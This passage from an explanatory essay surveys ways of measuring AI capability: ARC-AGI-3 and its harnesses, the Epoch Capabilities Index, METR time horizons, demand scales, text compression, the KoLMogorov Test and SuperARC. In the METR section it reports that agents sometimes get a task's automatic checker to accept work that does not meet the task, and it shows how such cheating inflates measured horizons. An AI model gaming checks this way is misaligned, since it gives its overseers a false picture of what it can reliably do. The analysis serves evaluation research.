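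The designers used program length in one place, to check that the games differ enough. They asked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. If the separate solutions are equally long, such a program is no longer than either of them, so the second game adds little that is new. The check compares programs that people or machines have found, so it can miss an undiscovered shared solution.

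The scoring compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline. If people near the middle of those who finished a level needed h actions and the AI needed a, the AI earns

(h / a)²

for that level, with a limit on the credit for beating people. Taking twice as many actions therefore earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths. An AI that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, and then gets stuck, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25 = 10 per cent.

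At release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model, 0.50 per cent. A player that finished only the first level, at human efficiency, in one game out of thirteen would also score about 0.5 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to a model and manages its memory. On one game in early trials, Opus 4.6 scored 0 without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one that researchers had built for the public games. On another game, it scored 0 with or without it. The foundation therefore excluded such harnesses from its official results.

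This line was harder to draw for general memory features. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and summarise older parts of the game. The Decoder explains that the model had scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. The foundation replied that it used the same settings for every company to keep the comparison fair.

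OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, took both versions of the test in September. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
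|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum reasoning in the standard harness, so memory mattered more than thinking time. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from different harnesses. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent.

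Many researchers objected that competitors can't use OpenAI's adapter, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This is a good reason not to rank companies using the 99.9 per cent figure, and a trend line also needs results from the standard harness. But the adapter supplies memory rather than advice about the games, and an estimate of current ability should allow a system its normal memory, so the figure is probably a fair measure of what Astra can do with its usual software.

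### What a human ceiling can show

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. On this measure, it learned unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical person who finished them. This is a strict comparison, because a game could enter the test even if only two of the ten people who tried it solved it completely. "Humans can solve 100 per cent" therefore means that some people solved each game, and many members of the public would have scored below 100.

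But the score can't show how far beyond people a system has gone. Astra's average reduction in actions already exceeds the limit, so a successor that needed only a tenth of the human actions would get the same score. Removing the limit would help only a little. Every level takes some minimum number of moves, and a player who doesn't know the rules needs a few more to learn them. Once a system comes close to that minimum, a more intelligent one can't do noticeably better.

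The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in under six months is also weaker evidence of rapid progress than it seems. ARC Prize found that frontier models play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game, though it had expected them to solve games while wasting many moves. A modest improvement in understanding can therefore raise a game's score from near zero to near the maximum. Squaring the efficiency exaggerates this effect, because a game solved with many wasted moves earns very little credit.

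ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, since the games are small, predictable and have fixed goals. The series measures the gap between AI and people, so the foundation has to find a new gap each time models close the old one. One remaining candidate is the ability to learn through practice, which is close to what Chollet meant by intelligence. In July 2026, before Astra, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, and reported that they struggled to improve. But this approach needs tasks that people do better than AI, and a measure of superintelligence would have to work without them.

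### Scales fitted to results

Other measures take the difficulty of items from the results themselves. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale. In its simplest form, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. The formula can be turned round to give

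θ − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

so each success rate yields one difference between an ability and a difficulty. Suppose two models attempt three items many times each, with these results:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model B | 95% | 88% | 73% |

Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so the examiner can set model A's ability to 0. Its success rates then give the items difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Model B's success rates put its ability about 3, 2 and 1 above those difficulties, so all three items give it an ability of about 2. Real results never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that make the whole table of results most likely.

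Now suppose model C succeeds at every attempt on all three items. The scale has no highest score, but the data no longer determine where C belongs on it. Its ability could be 6, 60 or 600, because every high value fits about equally well. The examiner needs a fourth item that C sometimes fails. If C solves it half the time and B solves it 2 per cent of the time, the item's difficulty and C's ability are both about 5.9. This estimate depends on B's rare successes. If B had solved the item 1 per cent of the time, the estimate of C's ability would have been 6.6.

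The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits a curve that gives the expected score at every value of the index. If the curve is steep, a small gain in ability takes models from low scores to high ones, and the benchmark soon stops being useful. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch sets the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

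GPT-4 scored 125.8 points on this scale in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A Globaia chart that uses Epoch's data shows the newest score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

The same chart gives GPT-4 only 122 points. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores can move by a few points. A shift of 3.8 points equals about three months of progress at the recent pace. These shifts are inconvenient, but losing the older models' scores can be worse. Globaia had used a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, until a new version covered only the newest models and could no longer show progress since 2023.

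An index of this kind can give some evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the highest score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024. A smooth change of scale could turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, as in Hutter's chess example, but it could not remove a sudden one, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. The increase would therefore still be 90 per cent on the new scale, provided that the pace changed suddenly. That is difficult to establish from a small number of record-setting models with uncertain scores.

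### The time horizon

METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks that AI systems can complete take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its researchers estimate this time for each task, then fit a curve that uses it to predict an AI system's chance of success. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* says the tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine learning research, with some shorter computer tasks.

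Suppose a system completes 80 per cent of tasks that take an expert 1 hour and 20 per cent of those that take 16 hours. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so the midpoint is 4 hours, two doublings from each end. The horizon measures the expert's time, and the system itself might finish a 4-hour task in ten minutes.

METR's method is close to item response theory, except that METR fixes the difficulty of each task before testing any model. The C-test also fixes difficulty in advance, but measures it by program length, which doesn't necessarily correspond to anything people care about. A time horizon of four hours is much easier to understand than a score of 150 points or 12 bits.

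According to METR (2026), the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On METR's revised set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR could say only that the horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it calls measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks.

Few tasks are that long. When a model succeeds on most of the longest ones, as model C does, there are few failures from which to locate the midpoint. The human times are also less certain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR thinks that correcting errors in the task lengths may lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. Leaving out the public tasks, which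 make up about 15 per cent of the total, reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent but hardly changes those of most other models.

Cheating adds another uncertainty, because an agent can sometimes get a task's automatic checker to accept its work without doing what the task requires. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not regard the result as robust. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a model solves 50 per cent of 16-hour tasks honestly and cheats on another 30 per cent, and the curve is as steep as in the example above.

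| Treatment of cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 50% | 16 hours |
| Left out | 71% | about 40 hours |
| Counts as success | 80% | 64 hours |

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what a model reliably does. But it can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly.

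Other time-horizon tests have reached the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a separate set of tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. Astra solved nearly all of them, so the estimate of its time horizon is imprecise, ranging from 8 minutes to an hour.

Longer tasks would extend the scale, but timing people on them is slow. At 89 days per doubling, a horizon of 16 hours would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less than two years. Timing one person on one task of that length would take a year. Estimating the time is quicker, but the scale would then no longer rest on measured human times. Some problems have no human time at all, because nobody could solve them however long they worked, so the scale can't measure a system's ability to solve them.

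### Demand scales

Hernández-Orallo later joined a project that sets the difficulty of questions in advance, as the C-test does, but without measuring programs. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven concern mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, and five concern knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", with a written description and three examples for every level.

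GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a common rating for each. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. To isolate one ability, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that place no higher demand on any other. On 3,785 such questions about natural science, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 per cent correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Unlike a benchmark score, the ability should not depend on the mix of questions. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would have lowered the model's average to below 40 per cent but left its ability at 4.3.

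The profile can also explain a failure. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. In tests on 15 language models, predictions based on these ratings were more accurate on new kinds of task than those from methods that learn their own features. This is better evidence of validity than any complexity-based test had produced, although newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

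The approach falls between the C-test and fitted scales. A question's level does not change when new models arrive, and a model's score does not depend on other models. But a language model assigns the level using a verbal description that people find meaningful, so the level involves human judgement, which measuring difficulty by program length was supposed to avoid.

Zhou and colleagues say that the scales are open-ended and do not saturate. In principle, adding questions of level 7 or 8 would not change old scores. But the current descriptions put everything from level 5 upwards into one category, so someone would have to describe the higher levels and identify questions that belong there. A rater that can't solve a problem may still recognise that it is hard, but will have more trouble distinguishing level 8 from level 9. The hardest C-test items are also difficult to rate, but finding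 a shorter program can at least prove that a rating is too high.

### How they compare with complexity-graded tests

The table sets these measures against the requirements of comparable scores, problems beyond human ability, validity, resistance to special-purpose programs and practical cost.

| Measure | Comparable across years | Room above people | Evidence of general ability | Special preparation | Cost |
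|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-test and similar | Yes, with a fixed machine | Unlimited in theory | Weak, and mostly from people | Ready-made rules work well | Doubles with each bit |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Within one version and harness | Almost none | Not established | Private games limit it | Hand-made games, expensive runs |
| ECI | Roughly, since old scores shift | Up to the hardest benchmarks | Broad, across many benchmarks | Affects the underlying benchmarks | Low, since it reuses results |
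| Time horizon | While the tasks stay the same | Longer work, but not impossible work | Mostly software tasks | Cheating distorts scores | Long human timings |
| Demand scales | Yes, with fixed descriptions and rater | Needs new levels | Predicts success on new tasks | Rates unfamiliarity separately | Low once the questions exist |

The practical measures are more valid because they use tasks that people recognise as useful or as signs of learning. The ECI and the demand scales also draw on many kinds of task, so writing a program for one kind does little to raise the overall score. Developers can still train for many benchmarks at once, but a system that does well on all of them has to be fairly general.

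Neither game-based tests nor letter-series tests are clearly cheaper. Astra's best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human participants roughly $13 per game. Answers to letter series are cheap to mark, but rating the difficulty of long series is expensive.

Complexity-graded tests have their advantage above human level, where a program can still generate any number of problems that no person has solved. By contrast, ARC-AGI-3 needs people who can win its games, METR needs people to time on its tasks, and the ECI needs benchmark questions that have known answers but that the best model still gets wrong. METR's horizon became unreliable and ARC-AGI-3 became saturated within months of each other in 2026, because the people who built them could not supply harder tasks as fast as the models improved. Generated problems could provide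 those harder tasks for a fitted scale, but only if success on them correlates with success on the other tasks.

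## 2023 to 2026: Compression as a yardstick for language models

By 2026, METR had too few long tasks to reliably measure the time horizons of the best models. Text compression doesn't require tasks, since any new web page can serve as test material and a computer can check the resulting file size. In the 1990s, Dowe and Hajek wanted to add compression exercises to the Turing test. Large language models made the idea much easier to apply, because a language model is already a compressor.

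### How a language model compresses text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. Arithmetic coding, which dates from the 1970s, uses these probabilities to compress a text into one number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part for the actual symbol. It then divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. An unlikely symbol shrinks the interval more than a likely one, and a narrower interval takes more bits to specify.

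Suppose the text is "the" followed by a space, and a model gives these made-up probabilities:

| Symbol | Probability p | Bits, −log₂ p | Interval after this symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| h | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| e | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.6375 to 0.7375 |
| space | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.6375 to 0.6875 |

The width of the last interval is the product of the four probabilities, 0.05, and −log₂ 0.05 is 4.32 bits. Every binary fraction that begins 0.10101 lies inside the interval, so the encoder can store the text as the five bits 10101, compared with 32 bits in ordinary encoding. The decoder runs the same model. It reads 10101 as 0.65625, which lies in the part for t, so the first symbol is t. It then gets the model's probabilities for the next symbol and continues in the same way until it has recovered the text.

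Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole file, so the compressed size of a long file is almost exactly the sum of −log₂ p over its symbols. Developers minimise the same sum when they train a language model on text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that they are therefore training the model to compress.

Dividing the sum by the number of characters gives bits per character, which is 4.32 / 4 = 1.08 in the example. Lower values mean better compression. Bits per token would be misleading because models split text into tokens of different lengths. A model that uses 2.4 bits for each four-character token compresses better (0.6 bits per character) than one that uses 2.1 bits for each three-character token (0.7 bits per character).

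### Mahoney's proposal and the Hutter Prize

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney (1999) argued that predicting how "Roses are" continues takes the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?" To compare programs with people, he used experiments by Claude Shannon (1951) and Cover and King (1978) in which people predicted the next character of English prose. The experiments put the information content of English at no more than 1.3 bits per character, which no compression program had reached by 1999. Mahoney later argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test.

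Marcus Hutter has funded a prize for text compression since 2006. The organisers run it because compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures", according to the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. Contestants originally compressed the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of Wikipedia. Since 2020 they have compressed the first billion, a file called enwik9.

Under the Hutter Prize rules, someone who lowers the record from L bytes to S receives

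€500,000 × (L − S) / L

if the improvement is at least 1 per cent. The size includes the software as well as the compressed text. Contestants may tune their programs to this one file, even if the programs fail on every other. The software has to work within 50 hours and 10 GB of memory, and Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, adds that it can't use graphics processors, the chips on which most large models run.

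The Hutter Prize record was 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.886 bits per byte, as of April 2026, according to *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set it in September 2024 and earned €7,950 for a 1.59 per cent improvement.

The human figure of 1.3 bits per character was a poor target. In 2007 the record on the smaller file reached 1.319, and the Slashdot reader Baldrson, in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold*, expected the next winner to reach human performance. The next winner reached 1.278 in 2009, with a program that could only compress. The comparison was also loose, because the human experiments used prose with only letters and spaces, whereas the Wikipedia file is full of repetitive markup. Furthermore, 1.3 was an upper limit on the information in English, which gives little indication of how much intelligence is needed to reach it.

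### Whether to count the size of the model

A compressed file can't be read without its decompressor, so the decompressor's size has to count too. Otherwise, someone could put the entire text into the decompressor and reduce the file to nothing. For the same reason, the two-part messages of the Minimum Message Length principle include the length of the theory.

Large language models can compress text better than standard programs, but not if the size of the model is counted. Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to compress enwik9, a 1 GB file of Wikipedia text, to 8.3 per cent of its size. LZMA2, the method used by 7-Zip, compressed it to 23.0 per cent. But at two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 GB, so the model and the compressed text together are about 140 times as large as the original file.

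With enough text, a larger model can save more space than it takes up. The next table extends these results to other amounts of text, assuming that each program would compress all of it as well as it compressed enwik9. Each figure is the combined size of the compressed text and the model, in gigabytes. LZMA2 itself takes up almost no space.

| Amount of text | LZMA2 | Chinchilla 1B | Chinchilla 7B | Chinchilla 70B |
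|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | **0.23** | 2.1 | 14.1 | 140.1 |
| 100 GB | 23 | **13** | 24 | 148 |
| 2,000 GB | 460 | 228 | **218** | 306 |
| 10,000 GB | 2,300 | 1,132 | 1,034 | **970** |

Each row has a different winner, so unless the model's size is left out, the ranking depends on how much text the examiner chooses.

A trained network has to be very small to help compress the Hutter Prize's one-gigabyte file, because its weights count toward the total size. *cmix-obias*, the source code of a 2026 submission, includes one with 23,002 bytes of weights, which has to shorten the compressed text by more than that to be worth including. A network can avoid adding these bytes by starting untrained and learning from the text as it compresses it. The decompressor repeats the learning, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain the weights. The program nncp works this way and leads Mahoney's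 *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs by total size regardless of time or memory. It reduces enwik9 to 107,261,318 bytes, including 628,955 for the program.

Counting everything, including the model's weights, is right for finding a short description of one particular file, which is what K measures. It makes less sense for judging a general system, whose weights also serve thousands of other tasks. But an examiner who leaves the weights out has to make sure they don't already contain the test text.

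### Images and speech

Delétang and colleagues also gave Chinchilla data it had not trained on. They cut a gigabyte each of greyscale photographs and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces, converted the bytes to text characters and had the model predict them.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |
| PNG, an image format | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% |
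| FLAC, an audio format | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 107.8% |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |

These figures are compressed sizes as a share of the original, excluding the models' weights. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla 43.4 per cent for photographs and 16.4 per cent for speech, but the ranking is the same. Chinchilla, a text model, beat two formats designed for pictures and sound, while the small network more than doubled the size of everything except Wikipedia.

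Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it must have picked up the patterns from the earlier part of each piece. This is good evidence that its skill at prediction extends beyond language, but weaker evidence of general intelligence. Neighbouring pixels and sound samples tend to be similar, and a predictor can gain a lot by using that similarity.

### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that compress better also do better on ordinary benchmarks. They compared 31 public models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The models compressed 131 million characters of web pages, 98 million of computer code and 101 million of mathematics papers, all from the second half of 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. Twelve benchmarks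 measured the corresponding abilities: knowledge and common sense, programming, and mathematical reasoning.

The correlation between bits per character and the average benchmark score was −0.93, negative because fewer bits are better. A straight line predicted the average scores with a typical error of about 3 points. The correlation was close to −0.95 within each of the three areas, and between −0.88 and −0.95 for individual benchmarks. No earlier complexity-based test had such strong evidence of validity for machines.

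The line is less useful for comparing similar models. Llama-2-13B compressed web pages to 0.581 bits per character and Yi-34B to 0.572. On the line, that difference corresponds to about one point on the knowledge benchmarks, but Yi-34B scored six points higher. The correlation was also much weaker when the text didn't match the ability being tested, as when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the line for mathematics because those models predicted the benchmark questions suspiciously well and had probably been trained on some of them.

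The relation between compression and benchmark scores can't stay linear indefinitely. On the knowledge benchmarks, the worst compressor scored 47.9 with 0.649 bits per character, and the best scored 63.1 with 0.527. A line through these two points reaches a perfect score at about 0.23 bits per character. If web text contains more information per character than that, no model can compress it that far, and the line has to bend.

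Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found that programming ability followed the logarithm of bits per character, which gives a curve rather than a straight line. They gave the models light extra training to make the comparison fair, then measured compression on a large set of code the models had not seen. On the simplest logarithmic curve, going from 0.4 to 0.2 bits per character adds as many points as going from 0.2 to 0.1. Huang and colleagues' models used between 0.225 and 0.393 bits per character on code, a range narrow enough for part of a curve to look straight.

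### Models trained to reason

Huang and colleagues' results are all for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Companies fine-tune these models, training them further, before releasing them as assistants. Huang and colleagues say a fine-tuned model is no longer a general-purpose compressor, because it has learned to predict replies to questions rather than arbitrary text. They expect a base model's compression to be related to the scores of the assistant built on it, but the early evidence they cite comes only from mathematics and one family of models.

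Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further. It rewards a model for reaching correct answers, often after long written reasoning, rather than for predicting other people's text. Bits per character depends on the model's immediate prediction of each token, made without reasoning first. A model can therefore become much better at mathematics while its bits per character stay the same or get worse, and this measure may miss much of the progress since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. An examiner could let the model reason before every prediction, but it would then have to reason thousands of separate times for even a short text.

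### The KoLMogorov Test

A model can make more use of reasoning in *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for models that write code. The model sees a sequence of data and has to write the shortest program that prints it. The length of a correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. SuperARC, a test from the same period that its designers intended for superintelligence, also links intelligence to short descriptions.

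One of their examples is a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which takes 592 bits uncompressed. It begins with a list that has no pattern, followed by runs that go up by 3 (110, 113, 116 and so on), by 1 and by 5, and it ends by repeating part of the opening list. The standard compressor gzip, which looks for repetition, saves nothing. A language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits, and a program that builds the sequence from its five parts needs 320.

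Yoran and colleagues used a megabyte each of recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, cut into pieces of 128 bytes, with the speech in three formats. They also generated artificial sequences by running random programs in a small programming language they designed. The table gives the share of programs that printed the right sequence.

| Model | Speech | DNA | Text | Artificial sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
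| Llama-3.1-405B | 15% to 36% | 25% | 7% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 36% to 84% | 50% | 54% | 45% |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.1% or less | 0% | 0% | 92.5% |

Even the correct programs saved no space. Yoran and colleagues compressed GPT-4o's programs with gzip, and they were still 33 to 94 per cent longer than the same data compressed directly with gzip. In a sample of correct answers from Llama and GPT-4o on real data, more than 95 per cent had the sequence written out in the code.

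The examiners trained SeqCoder on a million artificial sequences paired with the programs that generated them. Its correct programs for such sequences were 44 per cent shorter than gzip's output, but it almost never reproduced real data. The Perl program of 2003 had also succeeded by using knowledge of how the examiner made the questions. The choice of reference machine also helped SeqCoder, because the examiners measured its programs in the small language that had generated the sequences and the other models' programs in Python.

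OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, did about as well as GPT-4o. All the general models date from 2024, and AI systems have become far better at programming since then, so these scores are a baseline rather than the state of the art in 2026. Yoran and colleagues set up a public leaderboard for later models.

"The KoLMogorov Test" says that its test can't saturate, because nobody can compute K, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and so a shorter program might always exist. But a 128-byte piece of speech may contain so little pattern that the best program is barely shorter than the data. Scores would then level off, and nobody could prove that they had reached the limit. Longer pieces offer more patterns to find, but the models also failed on them more often. Llama-3.1-405B reproduced 47 per cent of 16-byte pieces of speech in one format and 14 per cent of 128-byte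 pieces.

### Compression as a long-run measure

Every text contains details that no reader could predict, such as names, dates and spelling mistakes. These details set a minimum number of bits per character, but nobody knows what it is. Shannon's estimates for English ranged from 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, as Mahoney recalls in *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*. Llama-2-70B compressed Huang and colleagues' web pages to only 0.527. Shannon worked with a different kind of text, so the results don't conflict, but his range can't serve as the minimum for a modern test.

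The position of the floor determines what a series of scores means. Suppose the best model's bits per character fall over four years as in the second column:

| Year | Bits per character | Excess if the floor is 0.35 | Excess if it is 0.40 | Excess if it is 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
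| 4 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.005 |

If the floor is 0.40, the avoidable part of the file halves every year. If the floor is 0.35, progress is slowing down, because the avoidable part shrinks by 40 per cent in the first year and 25 per cent in the last. If the floor is 0.42, progress is speeding up, because the annual reduction rises from 56 per cent to 83 per cent. To detect an intelligence explosion, an examiner would have to know the floor to within about a hundredth of a bit.

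The average over all characters also obscures how well a model predicts the hardest parts of a text. Suppose a 1,000-character passage ends with the three-digit result of a difficult calculation. A model that has to guess needs about 10 bits to encode the result, while one that can do the calculation needs almost none. The difference is only 0.01 bits per character, and slightly better prediction of punctuation might lower the average by as much. A system far above human level in mathematics could therefore score only a little better than its predecessor. If the writer got the calculation wrong, the system would even need more bits than a model that guessed, because it would give the correct answer a high probability.

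Contamination has a larger effect. If a model that needs 0.60 bits per character has memorised 5 per cent of the test text, its score falls to 0.57. On Huang and colleagues' web pages, that difference corresponds to nearly four benchmark points, without any gain in ability. Old Wikipedia text is especially risky, because most language models have probably trained on it. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports 0.939 bits per byte on the 100-million-byte Wikipedia file with a small language model. To rule out memorisation, Tacconelli also tested a document published after the model's training data ended, and got 0.723. This shows that the model can compress new text well, but not how much memorisation helped on Wikipedia, because the new document may have been easier to predict.

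Using fresh text for every test prevents memorisation but makes scores from different years harder to compare. For example, web pages may become more predictable as language models write more of them. Examiners can correct for this by running old models on the new text, if they are still available and their owners reveal the models' probabilities.

Compression doesn't test action or planning, the same fault that Legg and Hutter found in the C-test. A bad prediction adds a few bits to the compressed file, but the model is then given the correct symbol before it predicts the next one, whereas a system that acts has to continue from the results of its mistakes. Delétang and colleagues saw this effect when they had Chinchilla fill in the missing halves of photographs, basing each prediction on its own earlier output. The errors accumulated, and the pictures got worse the further the model went.

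## 2025 to 2026: SuperARC, a test for superintelligence

SuperARC, like the KoLMogorov Test, requires AI models to produce short descriptions of data, but its designers intend it for systems far above human level. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) released *SuperARC* as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. They gave the test to 28 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best scored 0.042 and the newest scored 0.

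Hector Zenil, who leads the group, defined superintelligence in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) as being "flawless" at picking out the key features of data and predicting whatever is predictable. This is narrower than the usual meaning. He models it on science, where, for example, astronomers collected the positions of the planets and then found a few laws that reproduce them. He regards those laws as a compressed version of the observations.

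### How CTM and BDM estimate complexity

Most tests in this field use a file compressor or Levin's Kt in place of K. SuperARC uses two related methods, the Coding Theorem Method (CTM) and the Block Decomposition Method (BDM).

CTM is based on a theorem about random programs. If P(x) is the chance that a random program prints the string x, then

K(x) ≈ −log₂ P(x)

up to a constant that depends on the reference machine. As under the universal prior, strings with short programs come up most often. CTM works backwards from this. It runs an enormous number of very small programs, counts how often each string comes out and converts the frequency into bits. If one program in 128 prints 0000 and one in 512 prints 0110, the estimates are 7 and 9 bits.

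The programs are Turing machines with only a few states. For machines this small, mathematicians know the Busy Beaver value, the largest number of steps any of them can take before halting. A machine that is still running after that many steps will never halt, so the examiner can stop it. But the number of machines grows so fast with the number of states that CTM is practical only for short strings.

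BDM extends the estimates to longer strings. It cuts a string into blocks, looks up the CTM value of each distinct block and adds the logarithm of the number of times, m, that the block occurs:

BDM(x) = Σ (CTM(block) + log₂ m)

With the made-up values above, the string 0000 0110 0000 0000 has a BDM of 7 + log₂ 3 + 9 + log₂ 1, or about 17.6 bits. Repeating a block adds little to the total, as it should.

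The formula counts the blocks but ignores their order. Suppose a string consists of 50 non-overlapping copies of each of these two blocks. BDM gives it about 27 bits, whether the blocks alternate or come in random order. Specifying one of the roughly 10²⁹ possible orders takes about 96 bits, so the estimate is far too low for nearly all such strings. BDM can overestimate or underestimate K, whereas a file compressor can only overestimate it.

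Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that a different block size can change which of two strings counts as more complex, and that BDM may miss a pattern that crosses the boundary between blocks. They also explain that BDM behaves like a statistical measure over long distances, so, like file compressors, it would miss the rule behind a long run of digits of π.

### The task and the score

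In the main test, SuperARC-seq, the model has to give a formula that exactly reproduces each of 100 short binary sequences. The designers sort the answers into four classes, illustrated here with the sequence 1001000010000001, which has a 1 at every position that is a perfect square.

| Class | Example of an answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and neither of the next two | 1 if the position is a perfect square, otherwise 0 | 1 |
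| Ordinal | 1 at positions 1, 4, 9 and 16, otherwise 0 | 1/10 |
| Print | 1001000010000001 | 1/100 |
| Incorrect | 1 at every third position, starting with the first | 0 |

The weights make sense for this sequence because the first answer also predicts the next 1, at position 25, while the ordinal answer predicts zeros forever and the print answer predicts nothing.

If ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers in the first three classes, the score is

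φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Each δ is a factor that is supposed to reward compression. For a single answer it is

δ = tanh( nBDM(sequence) / nBDM(formula) )

where nBDM is BDM rescaled to run from 0, for a single symbol repeated throughout, to 1, for the most complex string of the same size. The function tanh keeps the result below 1. If the formula is as complex as the sequence, the ratio is 1 and δ is 0.762. A ratio of 2 gives 0.964. The factor for a whole class is the harmonic mean of its answers' factors.

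| Model | Answers | Calculation | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
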